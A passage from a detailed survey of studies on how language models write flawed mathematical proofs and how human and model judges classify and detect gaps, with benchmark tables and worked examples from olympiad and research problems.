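- Calculation mistakes count only if they undermine the conclusion.

Invented facts were the most frequent fallacy in four of the five models. Proposals without verification were second overall, and often began with a phrase such as "It is easy to show that". Proof by example, like trial and error, was more common in problems with a final answer, probably because a model can guess a formula from small cases, which doesn't help when the problem asks for a proof.

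One of their examples is a problem about functions f from the integers to the integers that satisfy

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b.

The model tried f(n) = kn + c and correctly found that this works when f is zero everywhere or when f(n) = 2n + c. The argument is missing the case of functions not of the form kn + c, which the model dismissed with the remark that they lead to "more complex conditions that are difficult to satisfy". Its conclusion lists the right functions, but the final answer it then states leaves out the zero function.

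The case takes only a few lines to close. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b). Applied to a + b, this turns the original equation into f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(0) + 2f(a + b). Setting b = 0 there gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0), and substituting that back leaves

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0).

So f(n) − f(0) is additive, and an additive function on the integers is a constant times n. Every solution does therefore have the form kn + c. The argument is short, but it is the part of the problem that needs an idea, whereas the model's substitution is routine, so an olympiad grader would be unlikely to consider the omission minor.

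In one example of an invented fact, the problem concerns n blocks that each weigh at least 1 and together weigh 2n. A model claimed that any two different totals made from the blocks differ by at least 1. Mahdavi and colleagues refute this with blocks weighing 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, because the first two differ by only 0.5. Even if it were true, the claim would not have helped, because the problem requires the possible totals to be close together and the claim would put them far apart.

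### Five thousand proofs marked right or wrong

Both studies found too few correct proofs to show much about how good and bad ones differ. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is larger and more balanced, with 5,062 proofs that six models from early to mid-2025 wrote for 1,010 problems. Most of the problems come from high-school olympiads and about 16% from undergraduate contests. Over four weeks, thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds marked the proofs as correct or incorrect, with a short reason for each, and accepted 43% of them.

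Under the judges' written rule on omissions, a proof passed if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points. A passing proof could contain a small calculation error, skip a step that followed without much reasoning, or miss an edge case that was easy to settle. A proof failed if the model called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, extended a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that a quick search didn't turn up. The models had been instructed in the prompt not to skip steps, so the judges were to assume that a model that called a step trivial could not derive it.

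By this standard, the Seldens' "real thing" would surely pass even if it is read as leaving out n = 1 and n = 2. The proof that forgets the odd numbers would presumably fail, because half of all cases is too many to count as an edge case. Proofs labeled "correct" in this collection can therefore still have gaps, and an estimate of how often models leave out a case will miss the small omissions if it relies on these labels.

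Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs, because two judges with error rate p agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which is about 0.904 when p is 0.05. The estimate assumes that judges err independently. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, both judges will tend to miss them, and the true error rate will be higher. A list of potential problems drawn up by o4-mini, which the judges could see after the first few hundred proofs, may also have influenced them. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges' verdicts had moved towards o4-mini's and found no significant change.

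The coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. In the calculus experiment with 109 mathematicians, pointing out the gap did not bring the mathematicians closer to agreement. The judges' shared written rule may explain part of the difference, but they also had more similar backgrounds and read more elementary proofs. Agreement is lower on the full scale from 0 to 7. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts check 50 solutions with errors inserted by a model. The experts gave the same score in 51% of cases and never differed by more than one point. A one-point difference between two proofs therefore means little, although labels of right and wrong are fairly reliable.

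Dekoninck and colleagues compared answers with proofs on 112 problems from 2025 American contests that ask only for a final answer. They kept the solutions with correct answers and had judges read the reasoning. The three strongest models had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, so that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. That rate is far higher than the 0 to 14.3% in *Brains vs. Bytes*, but the models were newer, the problems were easier and the standard allowed minor omissions. The more useful result may be the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which final-answer grading could not have revealed.

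In one failure described in the judges' notes, Grok 3 Mini had to prove that certain points always lie on a triangle's inscribed circle. It tested particular triangles, found that the numbers did not quite match, attributed the differences to rounding, and declared the result true for every acute triangle.

In another, DeepSeek-R1 was working with positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. It had shown that a sum S is at least 3 − M/3, where M is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c. It then showed that M is at least 3 and concluded that S is at least 2. This does not follow, because a larger M makes 3 − M/3 smaller, so the lower bound is at most 2. A different argument proves that S is at least 2, so checking numerical examples would not have exposed the mistake.

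Still, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an explicit statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of them.

### Scores in 2026

These results all describe models that are well over a year old, and contest scores have risen very fast since. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the IMO, a gold-medal score (Richard Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said that graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. It also quotes a reader who found OpenAI's proof of one problem impenetrable. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result was less informative than it looked, because Google's system was already known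 to manage problems as hard as the ones it solved. An IMO score also depends heavily on which problems are chosen, since there are only six.

On the 2026 USAMO, held in March, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 98.2%, losing less than one point out of 42 on average. The best open model in the comparison, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scored 60.7%. A year earlier, the highest mark the experts gave was 30%. In 2026, however, three language models marked each solution first, and people then reviewed all the results. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* (2026), a secondary account, reports that this review changed only three scores, by at most two points each.

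The reasons for lost points are less well documented than the scores. Intelligibberish describes GPT-5.4's one significant failure, on Problem 5, where it argued that the statement to be proved was false and gave an invalid counterexample. This error is more serious than a gap, but hard for a grader to miss. The human judges in *Beyond Benchmarks* noted that proofs by Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, were often too short and left out important details, while GPT-5.4's were the easiest to follow. So weaker models, at least, were still making the kind of omissions that graders complained about in 2025.

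MathArena, the platform behind these USAMO figures, has also had official juries mark model solutions to two undergraduate contests. The jury of the 2025 Putnam competition knew that the solutions came from language models, but the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition did not. Hiding the source is safer, because mathematicians read the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. On the Putnam, a DeepSeek model working within a larger proof-writing system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

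In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores on that year's IMO, as AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the organizers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Deedy Das, an investor, ran his own test and reported 42 out of 42 for four more AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

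A perfect paper means that graders found nothing in six proofs that deserved a deduction under olympiad conventions. It is much weaker evidence of how often the same system leaves a gap. Suppose a model's solutions contained a fault worth at least a point one time in ten, independently from problem to problem. The model would still have a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of a perfect paper, and if several such models entered, at least one would very likely score 42. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a software company's account of its own test on the 2026 problems, similarly warns that small changes to the prompt or the number of retries can alter a score based on so few problems. Graders would have to read hundreds of proofs by the same model to tell a fault rate of one in ten from one in a hundred, and for the strongest models of 2026 the contests don't supply nearly that many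 new problems in a year.

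## Studies that sort failed proofs by type of error

The USAMO graders sorted errors into four classes, none of them for missing cases. Four other studies use finer labels. Their problems come from school and university courses, olympiad inequalities, olympiad combinatorics, and research papers on routing robots. All four use a language model to judge the proofs, so the results depend on that judge as well as on the choice of labels.

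### Ten labels for a failed proof

Guo and colleagues built RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems, with 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Each of ten models, most of them from the first half of 2025, wrote one proof for every problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs and passed just under 60% of those by two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.5% of those by o3, and 14% of those by o1 and the original DeepSeek-R1. About 1,400 of the 2,000 proofs failed.

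For each failed proof, the judge could tick any number of ten labels, plus "others". Five of the ten bear directly on gaps:

- Wrong division is a split into cases that misses a possibility or has overlapping cases.
- Boundary neglect means ignoring endpoints, edge cases or limiting situations, as in calling √x differentiable on [0, 1] without checking x = 0, where it isn't.
- A vague argument relies on intuition, a picture or the word "obvious".
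- A hidden assumption is the use of a theorem or operation whose conditions the proof has not established.
- An incomplete proof lacks an essential component or stops before the end.

These definitions don't separate the faults cleanly. Overlapping cases count as "wrong division" even though they don't harm a proof. One example of a hidden assumption is exchanging a limit and an integral without justification, the step that the 109 mathematicians disagreed about in the calculus experiment. The judge's instructions list a missing base case under "incomplete proof", so the induction that starts only at n = 0 and never reaches the odd numbers would probably get that label rather than "wrong division". Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement is an example of both an incomplete proof and a "transformation error", Guo and colleagues' label for replacing the statement with a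 different or weaker one.

The table gives the share of failed proofs with each label, averaged over the ten models. The second column comes from repeating the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | 54% | 74% |
| Logic violation | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | 28% | 65% |
| Invalid construction | 8% | 15% |
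| Boundary neglect | 7% | 13% |
| Over-generalization | 7% | 16% |
| Circular reasoning | 5% | 3% |
| Transformation error | 3% | 11% |
| Wrong division | 1% | 4% |
| Others | 13% | 11% |

Gemini counted only about two dozen cases of wrong division among the 1,400 failures. Vague arguments and hidden assumptions are each several times as common as boundary neglect.

### How much the judge matters

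Guo and colleagues call the two judges' distributions highly consistent, and the same four labels are the most common for both. But GPT-5 attached more labels to each failed proof, about 3.2 compared with Gemini's 2.0, and reported vague arguments and hidden assumptions about twice as often, even though it failed slightly fewer proofs. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they let a judge accept an obvious claim if the overall logic is sound but also define reliance on "obvious" as an error. Two judges could easily apply these rules differently.

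The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about particular models. With Gemini as judge, only 5% and 12% of the failed proofs by the two Gemini versions contained a vague argument, compared with an average of 32%. Guo and colleagues suggest that these low rates may help explain why those models did best. With GPT-5 as judge, the rates were 66% and 74%, slightly above the average of 64%. Gemini's proofs may therefore have seemed precise only because Gemini judges its own style of writing leniently. The two judges were closer on o3, at 18% and 24%.

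Annotators reread 240 proofs, 60 from each of four models, and checked only whether each one passed or failed. Their verdicts correlated strongly with those of the judge, Gemini (0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But nobody measured how often Gemini picked the right label, so this human check doesn't show which set of labels is better.

When the humans and Gemini disagreed, it was usually because Gemini was stricter, and one published case shows that this also happened with familiar theorems. The problem was to prove the usual test for divisibility by 11, which uses the alternating sum of a number's digits. The problem statement defined congruence (having the same remainder) and included rules for adding and subtracting congruences. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that 10ᵏ and (−1)ᵏ are congruent modulo 11 because 10 and −1 are. Gemini objected that the problem had given no rule for multiplying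 congruences.

Guo and colleagues consider this a misjudgement, because the problem doesn't restrict the theorems a solver may use. The disagreement over the Seldens' "gap" was similar, in that mathematicians didn't know what the class had already proved. Here the missing reason is short, since multiplying by a whole number is repeated addition. Such false rejections particularly inflate the count of "incomplete proof", which was already the most common label.

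### Checking the labels against the proofs

Guo and colleagues publish examples for every label. One example labelled "wrong division" clearly misses a case. A circle has centre O and a chord AB, and C is a point on the circle on the same side of AB as O. OpenAI's o4-mini had to prove that the angle ACB is half the angle AOB. It drew OC to create two isosceles triangles, OAC and OBC, with base angles x and y. It then wrote that the angle ACB is x + y, which is false when O lies outside the angle ACB.

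That holds only when O lies inside the angle ACB. If C is close enough to A or B, O lies outside, and the angle ACB is the difference between x and y. The theorem is still true, because the angle AOB is then twice that difference. A reader can fill the gap by repeating the model's calculation with a subtraction. The proof never mentions cases, so "wrong division" is a slightly odd name for the fault. As with "let n = 2m", the proof covers only part of the problem without stating the restriction.

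The other example of wrong division doesn't fit its label. Let f and g be continuous functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], with f increasing. The task is to show that the integral of f(g(x)) is at most the integral of f plus the integral of g. DeepSeek-R1's proof has one case for points where g(x) ≤ x and another for points where g(x) > x. The objection in the published note is that g may be below x in some places and above it in others. But the proof applies the cases to each x separately, and exactly one of them holds at each x, so the division is exhaustive.

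What fails is a claim in the second case, that 1 ≤ f(x) + g(x). If f(0.1) = 0 and g(0.1) = 0.3, the sum is only 0.3. This is an unjustified claim, and a false one. A different argument proves the theorem without any cases. Since f(t) is at most 1,

f(t) − t ≤ f(t)(1 − t),

and because f is increasing, the right side is at most the integral of f from t to 1. Putting t = g(x) and integrating over x gives the result.

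The two examples of boundary neglect are doubtful as well. In one, f is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and the problem is to prove that the integral of |f″/f| is at least 4. DeepSeek-R1 claimed that this integral is at least the integral of (f′/f)². According to the note, the second integral can be infinite because of its behavior at the endpoints. That is true, but it makes the claim false, not just unchecked at the endpoints. For f(x) = sin πx, the first integral is π² and the second is infinite.

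In the other, o4-mini had to prove that an isosceles trapezoid has equal base angles. The problem defines the figure as a trapezoid with two equal non-parallel sides. With AB parallel to CD and AD = BC, the model dropped perpendiculars DE and CF to line AB and showed that the right triangles ADE and BCF are congruent. The objection in the note is that in a rectangle E coincides with A, so there is no triangle ADE. But the problem's definition excludes rectangles, because their opposite sides are parallel.

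This proof has a gap that the note doesn't mention. Congruence makes the angles DAE and CBF equal, but whether these are the base angles depends on where E and F fall. In a slanted parallelogram, if E lies towards B from A, then F lies beyond B, and the two base angles add up to 180° instead of being equal. The model's argument would still apply, because AD = BC there too. The proof never uses the condition that rules out parallelograms. The same check exposed the gap in the earlier additive-function proof.

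So only one of the four published examples of wrong division and boundary neglect clearly has the fault its label describes. Four examples are too few to estimate how often the labels are wrong, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

An unjustified claim can also end up under a label that sounds like something else. In one of its proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to know that a function of an angle θ has a single critical point between 0 and π/2. It wrote that this "can be shown by analyzing" the function

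q(t) = eᵗ⁻¹/t + 1/t²

and went on. The suggestion is sound. A critical point requires q(sin θ) = q(cos θ), and since both terms of q decrease for t between 0 and 1, that forces sin θ = cos θ. The gap is load-bearing and takes two lines to fill. Guo and colleagues classify it as an incomplete proof, although "vague argument" would fit about as well.

### Right answers with unsound steps

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions for one kind of flaw at a time. It introduced IneqMath, whose 200 test problems are new olympiad-level inequalities written by IMO-level medallists. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. One language-model judge checks the final answer, and four others check the steps for, respectively, conclusions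 drawn from toy cases, logical gaps, unjustified numerical approximations and calculation errors. A solution counts as sound only if it passes all five judges.

A problem from the training set shows why the toy-case judge is needed. The task is to find the largest C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. A solver who tries a = b = c = ½ gets 3/√2, about 2.12, and that is the right answer. But the trial only shows that C can't be larger. To show that the sum never drops below 3/√2, one can treat the three roots as lengths of vectors. By the triangle inequality, their total is at least √(s² + (3 − s)²), where s = a + b + c, and this is smallest at s = 3/2. The symmetric guess happens to work here, unlike in the example from vEnhance's blog, but the reasoning behind it is just as faulty.

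Even the reference solution has a small gap. It cites Minkowski's inequality, which the dataset states for positive numbers, but the problem allows any real numbers. The inequality holds in the form needed, so few graders would object, but a strict judge could call its use here a hidden assumption.

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models from 2024 and early 2025. Requiring sound steps as well as a correct answer lowered a model's score by as much as 65.5 percentage points. Only 8.0% of o1's solutions were sound, and raising its limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (the units of text a model writes) made no difference. The newer o3 levelled off at about 31%.

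Calculation errors and rough approximations contribute to the fall, as well as gaps. The measured fall also depends on four judges being right. On solutions that people had labelled, the logical-gap judge agreed with the human verdict 96% of the time and the toy-case judge 91%, but the calculation judge only 71%. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be right on about 60% of solutions. Sheng and colleagues report an average of 0.93 on a combined measure of the judges' reliability, but that average includes the final-answer judge's perfect score.

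### Proofs that never had the main idea

The studies above tested models that are now old. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models available in the first half of 2026, giving each model four attempts at each of 100 combinatorics problems from olympiads and selection tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the proofs with problem-specific rubrics that allow only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. GPT-5.5, which was nearly perfect on the 2026 USAMO, was again the strongest, but 174 of its 400 proofs fell short of full marks.

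Each such proof has one primary reason for failure. The table gives the counts for every model, including proofs that could not be scored because their text was missing or badly formatted.

| Model | Below full marks (of 400) | Missing key idea | Wrong target | False lemma | Faulty induction | Unjustified leap | Incomplete cases | Unscored | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 85 | 32 | 23 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
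| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 120 | 29 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 245 | 108 | 44 | 43 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 271 | 107 | 42 | 37 | 41 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| SU-01 | 319 | 49 | 31 | 21 | 19 | 3 | 7 | 187 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 333 | 139 | 58 | 34 | 26 | 18 | 13 | 38 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 336 | 143 | 88 | 30 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 26 | 8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 349 | 122 | 106 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
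| Qwen3.6-35B | 352 | 160 | 83 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 11 | 28 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 363 | 180 | 75 | 19 | 15 | 23 | 8 | 21 | 22 |
| All models | 2,945 | 1,213 | 588 | 290 | 202 | 144 | 114 | 324 | 70 |

A missing key idea accounts for 41.2% of the failures. These proofs lack the invariant, construction or other device that the problem depends on. In another 20.0%, the model proved a different statement, optimized the wrong quantity or reached a wrong value. Most of the failures therefore involve more than a gap in an otherwise sound argument. False lemmas (9.8%), faulty inductions (6.9%), unjustified leaps (4.9%) and incomplete case analyses (3.9%) together make up 25.5%.

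In one near miss, GPT-5.5 left a gap in an otherwise strong proof for Problem 6 of the 2022 IMO. The problem concerns an n × n board filled with the numbers from 1 to n². An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than those of all its neighbours and moves through adjacent cells in increasing order. The task is to find the smallest possible number of such paths. The model correctly proved that there are at least 2n(n − 1) + 1, one for each pair of adjacent cells and one more for a single-cell path.

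The model tried to reach that number by setting aside some cells, no two of them adjacent, so that the rest would form a tree, a connected network without loops. If such cells exist, numbering the tree outwards from one cell and giving each set-aside cell a larger number than its neighbours produces exactly the right count. But the model justified their existence only by referring to a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern", which it neither fully described nor checked.

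The grader gave this proof 6 out of 7. For half of the problems, Zhang and colleagues also asked for an explicit object that a program could check, in this case a construction for the board. GPT-5.5's attempt failed the check, which lowered its combined score from 6 to 1. Zhang and colleagues report that high-scoring proofs that failed this check often had a hidden gap of this kind. A program can check a claim that something exists, at least for a particular n, but not every unjustified claim.

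Auditors manually checked 50 of the judge's scores, accepting 45, calling four borderline and rejecting one. The audit didn't cover the reasons for failure, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether people or a model assigned them. They describe the reasons as labels for the critiques of the proofs, so a fault the grader didn't mention may not have counted.

### Proofs about robot routes

In research problems, it can be harder for a model to tell which facts it may use. For *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) took 34 tasks from 11 published robotics papers. Finding the shortest route is often infeasible, so robots use faster methods that may return a longer one. Each task is to prove that a given method's route is never more than a certain number of times as long as the shortest route.

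Yang and colleagues found that models often assumed conditions that the problem didn't guarantee. A classic method for touring a set of places illustrates how a proof can depend on such a condition. Its tour is at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest one, provided that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. The method starts with the shortest network connecting all the places, which is no longer than the best tour because removing one leg from that tour leaves a network that also connects them. It then pairs up the places where an odd number of links meet, adding links whose total length is at most half that of the best tour. The combined links allow a walk that uses every link once, and skipping places already visited turns the walk into a tour. If a direct trip could be longer than a detour, this skipping could lengthen the route and break the bound.

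The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5, with GPT-5.2 as judge and the published proof for reference. Given only the problem and the method, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 9 of the 34 tasks and the other models on fewer. In the plain version of this test, the judge counted 160 unsupported inferences, by far the most frequent error, and 24 missing edge cases. An unsupported inference is a step of the form "since A, therefore B" where A isn't enough for B.

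These are counts of errors, not proofs, and one proof can contain several. The categories also don't add up to the printed totals. The seven kinds of logical error sum to 290, but the printed total is 272, perhaps because some errors have two labels. This discrepancy hardly affects which of the two categories is larger. Yang and colleagues ran eight versions of the test, with different hints and prompts, and unsupported inferences outnumbered missing edge cases by at least four to one in every version.

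### Matching the labels to the two kinds of gap

The table compares the four schemes. RFMDataset's shares are based on Gemini's judgments, and the path-planning counts come from the plain version of the test. The last column lists labels that could cover either kind of gap as well as other faults.

| Study | Mostly unjustified claims | Mostly missing cases | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Vague argument (32%), hidden assumption (28%) | Wrong division (1%), boundary neglect (7%), over-generalization (7%) | Incomplete proof (54%), transformation error (3%) |
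| Sheng and colleagues | Logical-gap judge | Toy-case judge | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | False lemma (9.8%), unjustified leap (4.9%) | Incomplete case analysis (3.9%) | Faulty induction (6.9%), wrong target (20.0%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Unsupported inference (160), inserted assumption (61), uncited non-standard result (12) | Missing edge cases (24), over-generalization (9) | Oversimplification (42), irrelevant or narrower problem (56) |

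Assigning error types to columns is a matter of judgement. Over-generalization is in the third column because a proof that checks n = 1, 3 and 5 leaves out every other n, but one could equally say that the proof asserts a general rule without giving a reason. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a false lemma also covers unsupported claims that resemble theorems.

Other collections use different categories. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has labels for unjustified leaps and unjustified assumptions but none for missing cases. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) sorts failures into four patterns, one of which, "premise smuggling", sounds much like a hidden assumption. When the task is narrow, categories can be defined so that they don't overlap. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models have to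 name the equations that justify a step. A model can name none when some would justify it, name some when none would, or name the wrong ones.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Vague arguments appear in 32% of RFMDataset's failures, and unjustified leaps are the primary reason for 4.9% of ComBench's. These shares don't show which models were more careful, because the two datasets count errors differently. A proof in RFMDataset can have several labels, so its shares add up to about 200%, or 320% with GPT-5 as judge. ComBench counts each proof once, so a vague step is not counted if the proof also lacks a key idea. The USAMO graders recorded only the first fault in a proof, which leaves out later errors. There could be many of these, since in the path-planning study the first error came on average about 24% of the way through the proof when the model had no hints.

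Which failures are included matters just as much. Dropping the ComBench proofs that lacked a key idea, had the wrong target or could not be scored leaves 820 proofs with a narrower main fault. Incomplete case analysis accounts for 14% of these instead of 3.9%, and unjustified leaps for 18% instead of 4.9%. These figures are probably more useful to someone trying to repair nearly finished proofs, although even some of the 820 may have been far from complete.

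In some collections, the researchers determine how common each type of error is. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct proofs, and 27 of their 77 test items (35%) had a "logical gap", more than any other kind of error. They explain that such gaps were easier to control and to spot, and that the category is broad and includes many unjustified claims. The 35% share therefore reflects how they built the test and doesn't show how models fail.

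Human and model labels may also differ. The human evaluators in *Brains vs. Bytes* often reported invented facts, but RFMDataset has no label for them, so a judge would have to put an invented theorem under "hidden assumption", "logic violation" or "others".

### Are missing cases rare, or under other labels?

The studies that count missing cases all report few of them. This may be because models seldom leave out a case, because judges put missing cases under other labels, or because worse errors hide them.

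Some missing cases are certainly counted under other labels. A missing base case counts as an incomplete proof in RFMDataset and as a faulty induction in ComBench. A proof that treats only part of a problem might count as having the wrong target. Studies of proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, also use other labels. *MathAdv* (2026) includes skipped cases under "incomplete proof", and *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) counts an incomplete case split among "unsolved goals", a label for any proof that ends with something left to prove.

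ComBench allows a rough test of how much this could matter. Even if all 202 faulty inductions were really missing cases, which is surely too many, adding them to the 114 incomplete case analyses would give only 316, fewer than the 434 false lemmas and unjustified leaps. Missing cases would outnumber unjustified claims only if a sizable share of the 588 wrong-target proofs had proved the right statement for some of the cases. The same test is inconclusive for RFMDataset, because "incomplete proof" covers more than half of all failures and the judge didn't record what was missing.

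There is also some evidence that more serious errors hide missing cases. A model that never finds the idea that leads to the cases is unlikely to lose marks mainly for forgetting one. If so, missing cases should make up a larger share of the failures of stronger models, and in ComBench they do. Among the proofs that could be scored, incomplete case analysis is the primary reason for 6.0% of the failures of the four strongest models and 3.5% of the failures of the other six. Unjustified leaps are slightly less common as the primary reason among the four strongest models, at 4.7% of failures compared with 5.9% for the others. The numbers are small, and four attempts at the same problem are not independent, so this evidence is only suggestive.

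RFMDataset shows a similar pattern for easier problems. Gemini labeled 12% of failures on the lowest of the four difficulty levels as having boundary neglect, and 7% on each higher level. The share of failures labeled as incomplete proofs rose from 34% on the lowest level to 60% on the highest. The 12% is uncertain because some models failed very few of the easiest problems.

The path-planning results are more mixed. When Yang and colleagues told the models the correct ratio, the judge counted 19 proofs of an irrelevant or narrower statement, down from 56, and 32 missing edge cases, up from 24. We would expect this increase if proving the wrong statement had been hiding missing cases. But when the models received both the ratio and the relevant lemmas, the judge counted 29 missing edge cases with one prompt and 17 with another, so the increase may be due to chance.

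Few failed proofs seem to have an incomplete list of cases as their main fault. It is much less certain how often a proof leaves out a possibility without listing cases at all, as o4-mini's proof about the circle did. To find out, annotators would have to check every proof, including those with worse faults and those that passed, for possibilities it leaves out, which none of these studies did.

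## Tests of whether automatic graders notice gaps

All four studies that sorted failed proofs used a language model as judge, so their counts left out any gap the judge overlooked. When models graded the USAMO 2025 proofs, they usually gave far more points than experts did. Researchers test automatic graders by giving them proofs that experts have already marked and comparing the verdicts. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that even strong graders pass many proofs that experts reject. It is less clear whether the graders overlook the gaps or see them and consider them harmless.

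### How to score a grader

Imagine a test set of 100 proofs, 80 of them valid. A grader that accepts everything is right 80% of the time without noticing a single gap. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on valid and invalid proofs separately. If a grader accepts V percent of the valid proofs and rejects I percent of the invalid ones, the harmonic mean of the two figures is

2 · V · I / (V + I).

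The grader that accepts everything has a V of 100 and an I of 0, so its harmonic mean is 0. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* and rejected 37.9% of the invalid ones. The ordinary average of these figures is about 67, but their harmonic mean is 2 · 96.4 · 37.9 / 134.3, or 54.4, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure.

Both percentages treat the experts' labels as correct, even for gaps that mathematicians disagree about.

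### 888 proofs marked by experts

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tests models as provers and as graders. The proving test has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The grading test has 888 model-written proofs annotated by experts with PhD-level training. Its developers dropped problems that models solved consistently, and kept proofs on which a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave conflicting verdicts over repeated attempts. Both tests are therefore harder than ordinary coursework, and graders would probably make fewer mistakes on a random sample of proofs.

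The annotators recorded the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. One proof contains both kinds of error. It was meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model showed that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, which makes it a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest. It mixed up two sign conventions along the way, which is a recoverable error. Its fatal error was never proving that a shortest curve exists. Without that proof, the argument shows only that no other curve can be the shortest. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive integer, because if N were the largest, N² could not exceed N, so N would have to be 1.

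The table gives percentages for all eleven models. The proving scores come from a grader that the developers trained for this purpose, and the grading scores come from comparing the models' grades with the expert labels. The last column also considers each model's reasons for its grades. Another language model compared these reasons with the experts' notes. It gave a correct rejection full credit if the reasons identified all the relevant errors, 0.75 if they identified the main one, and 0.5 if they matched the notes poorly.

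| Model | Undergraduate proofs passed | Doctoral proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 53.3 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 66.9 | 82.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
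| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 63.1 | 80.8 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 55.2 | 91.5 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 49.0 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 38.7 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 96.4 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

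Even GPT-5.5-xhigh, which is GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs. Its score on invalid proofs falls from 73.3 to 55.1 when its reasons are taken into account, so it rejected some of these proofs without finding the error that mattered. The second- and third-to-last models in the table have identical figures in three columns, which may be a copying error.

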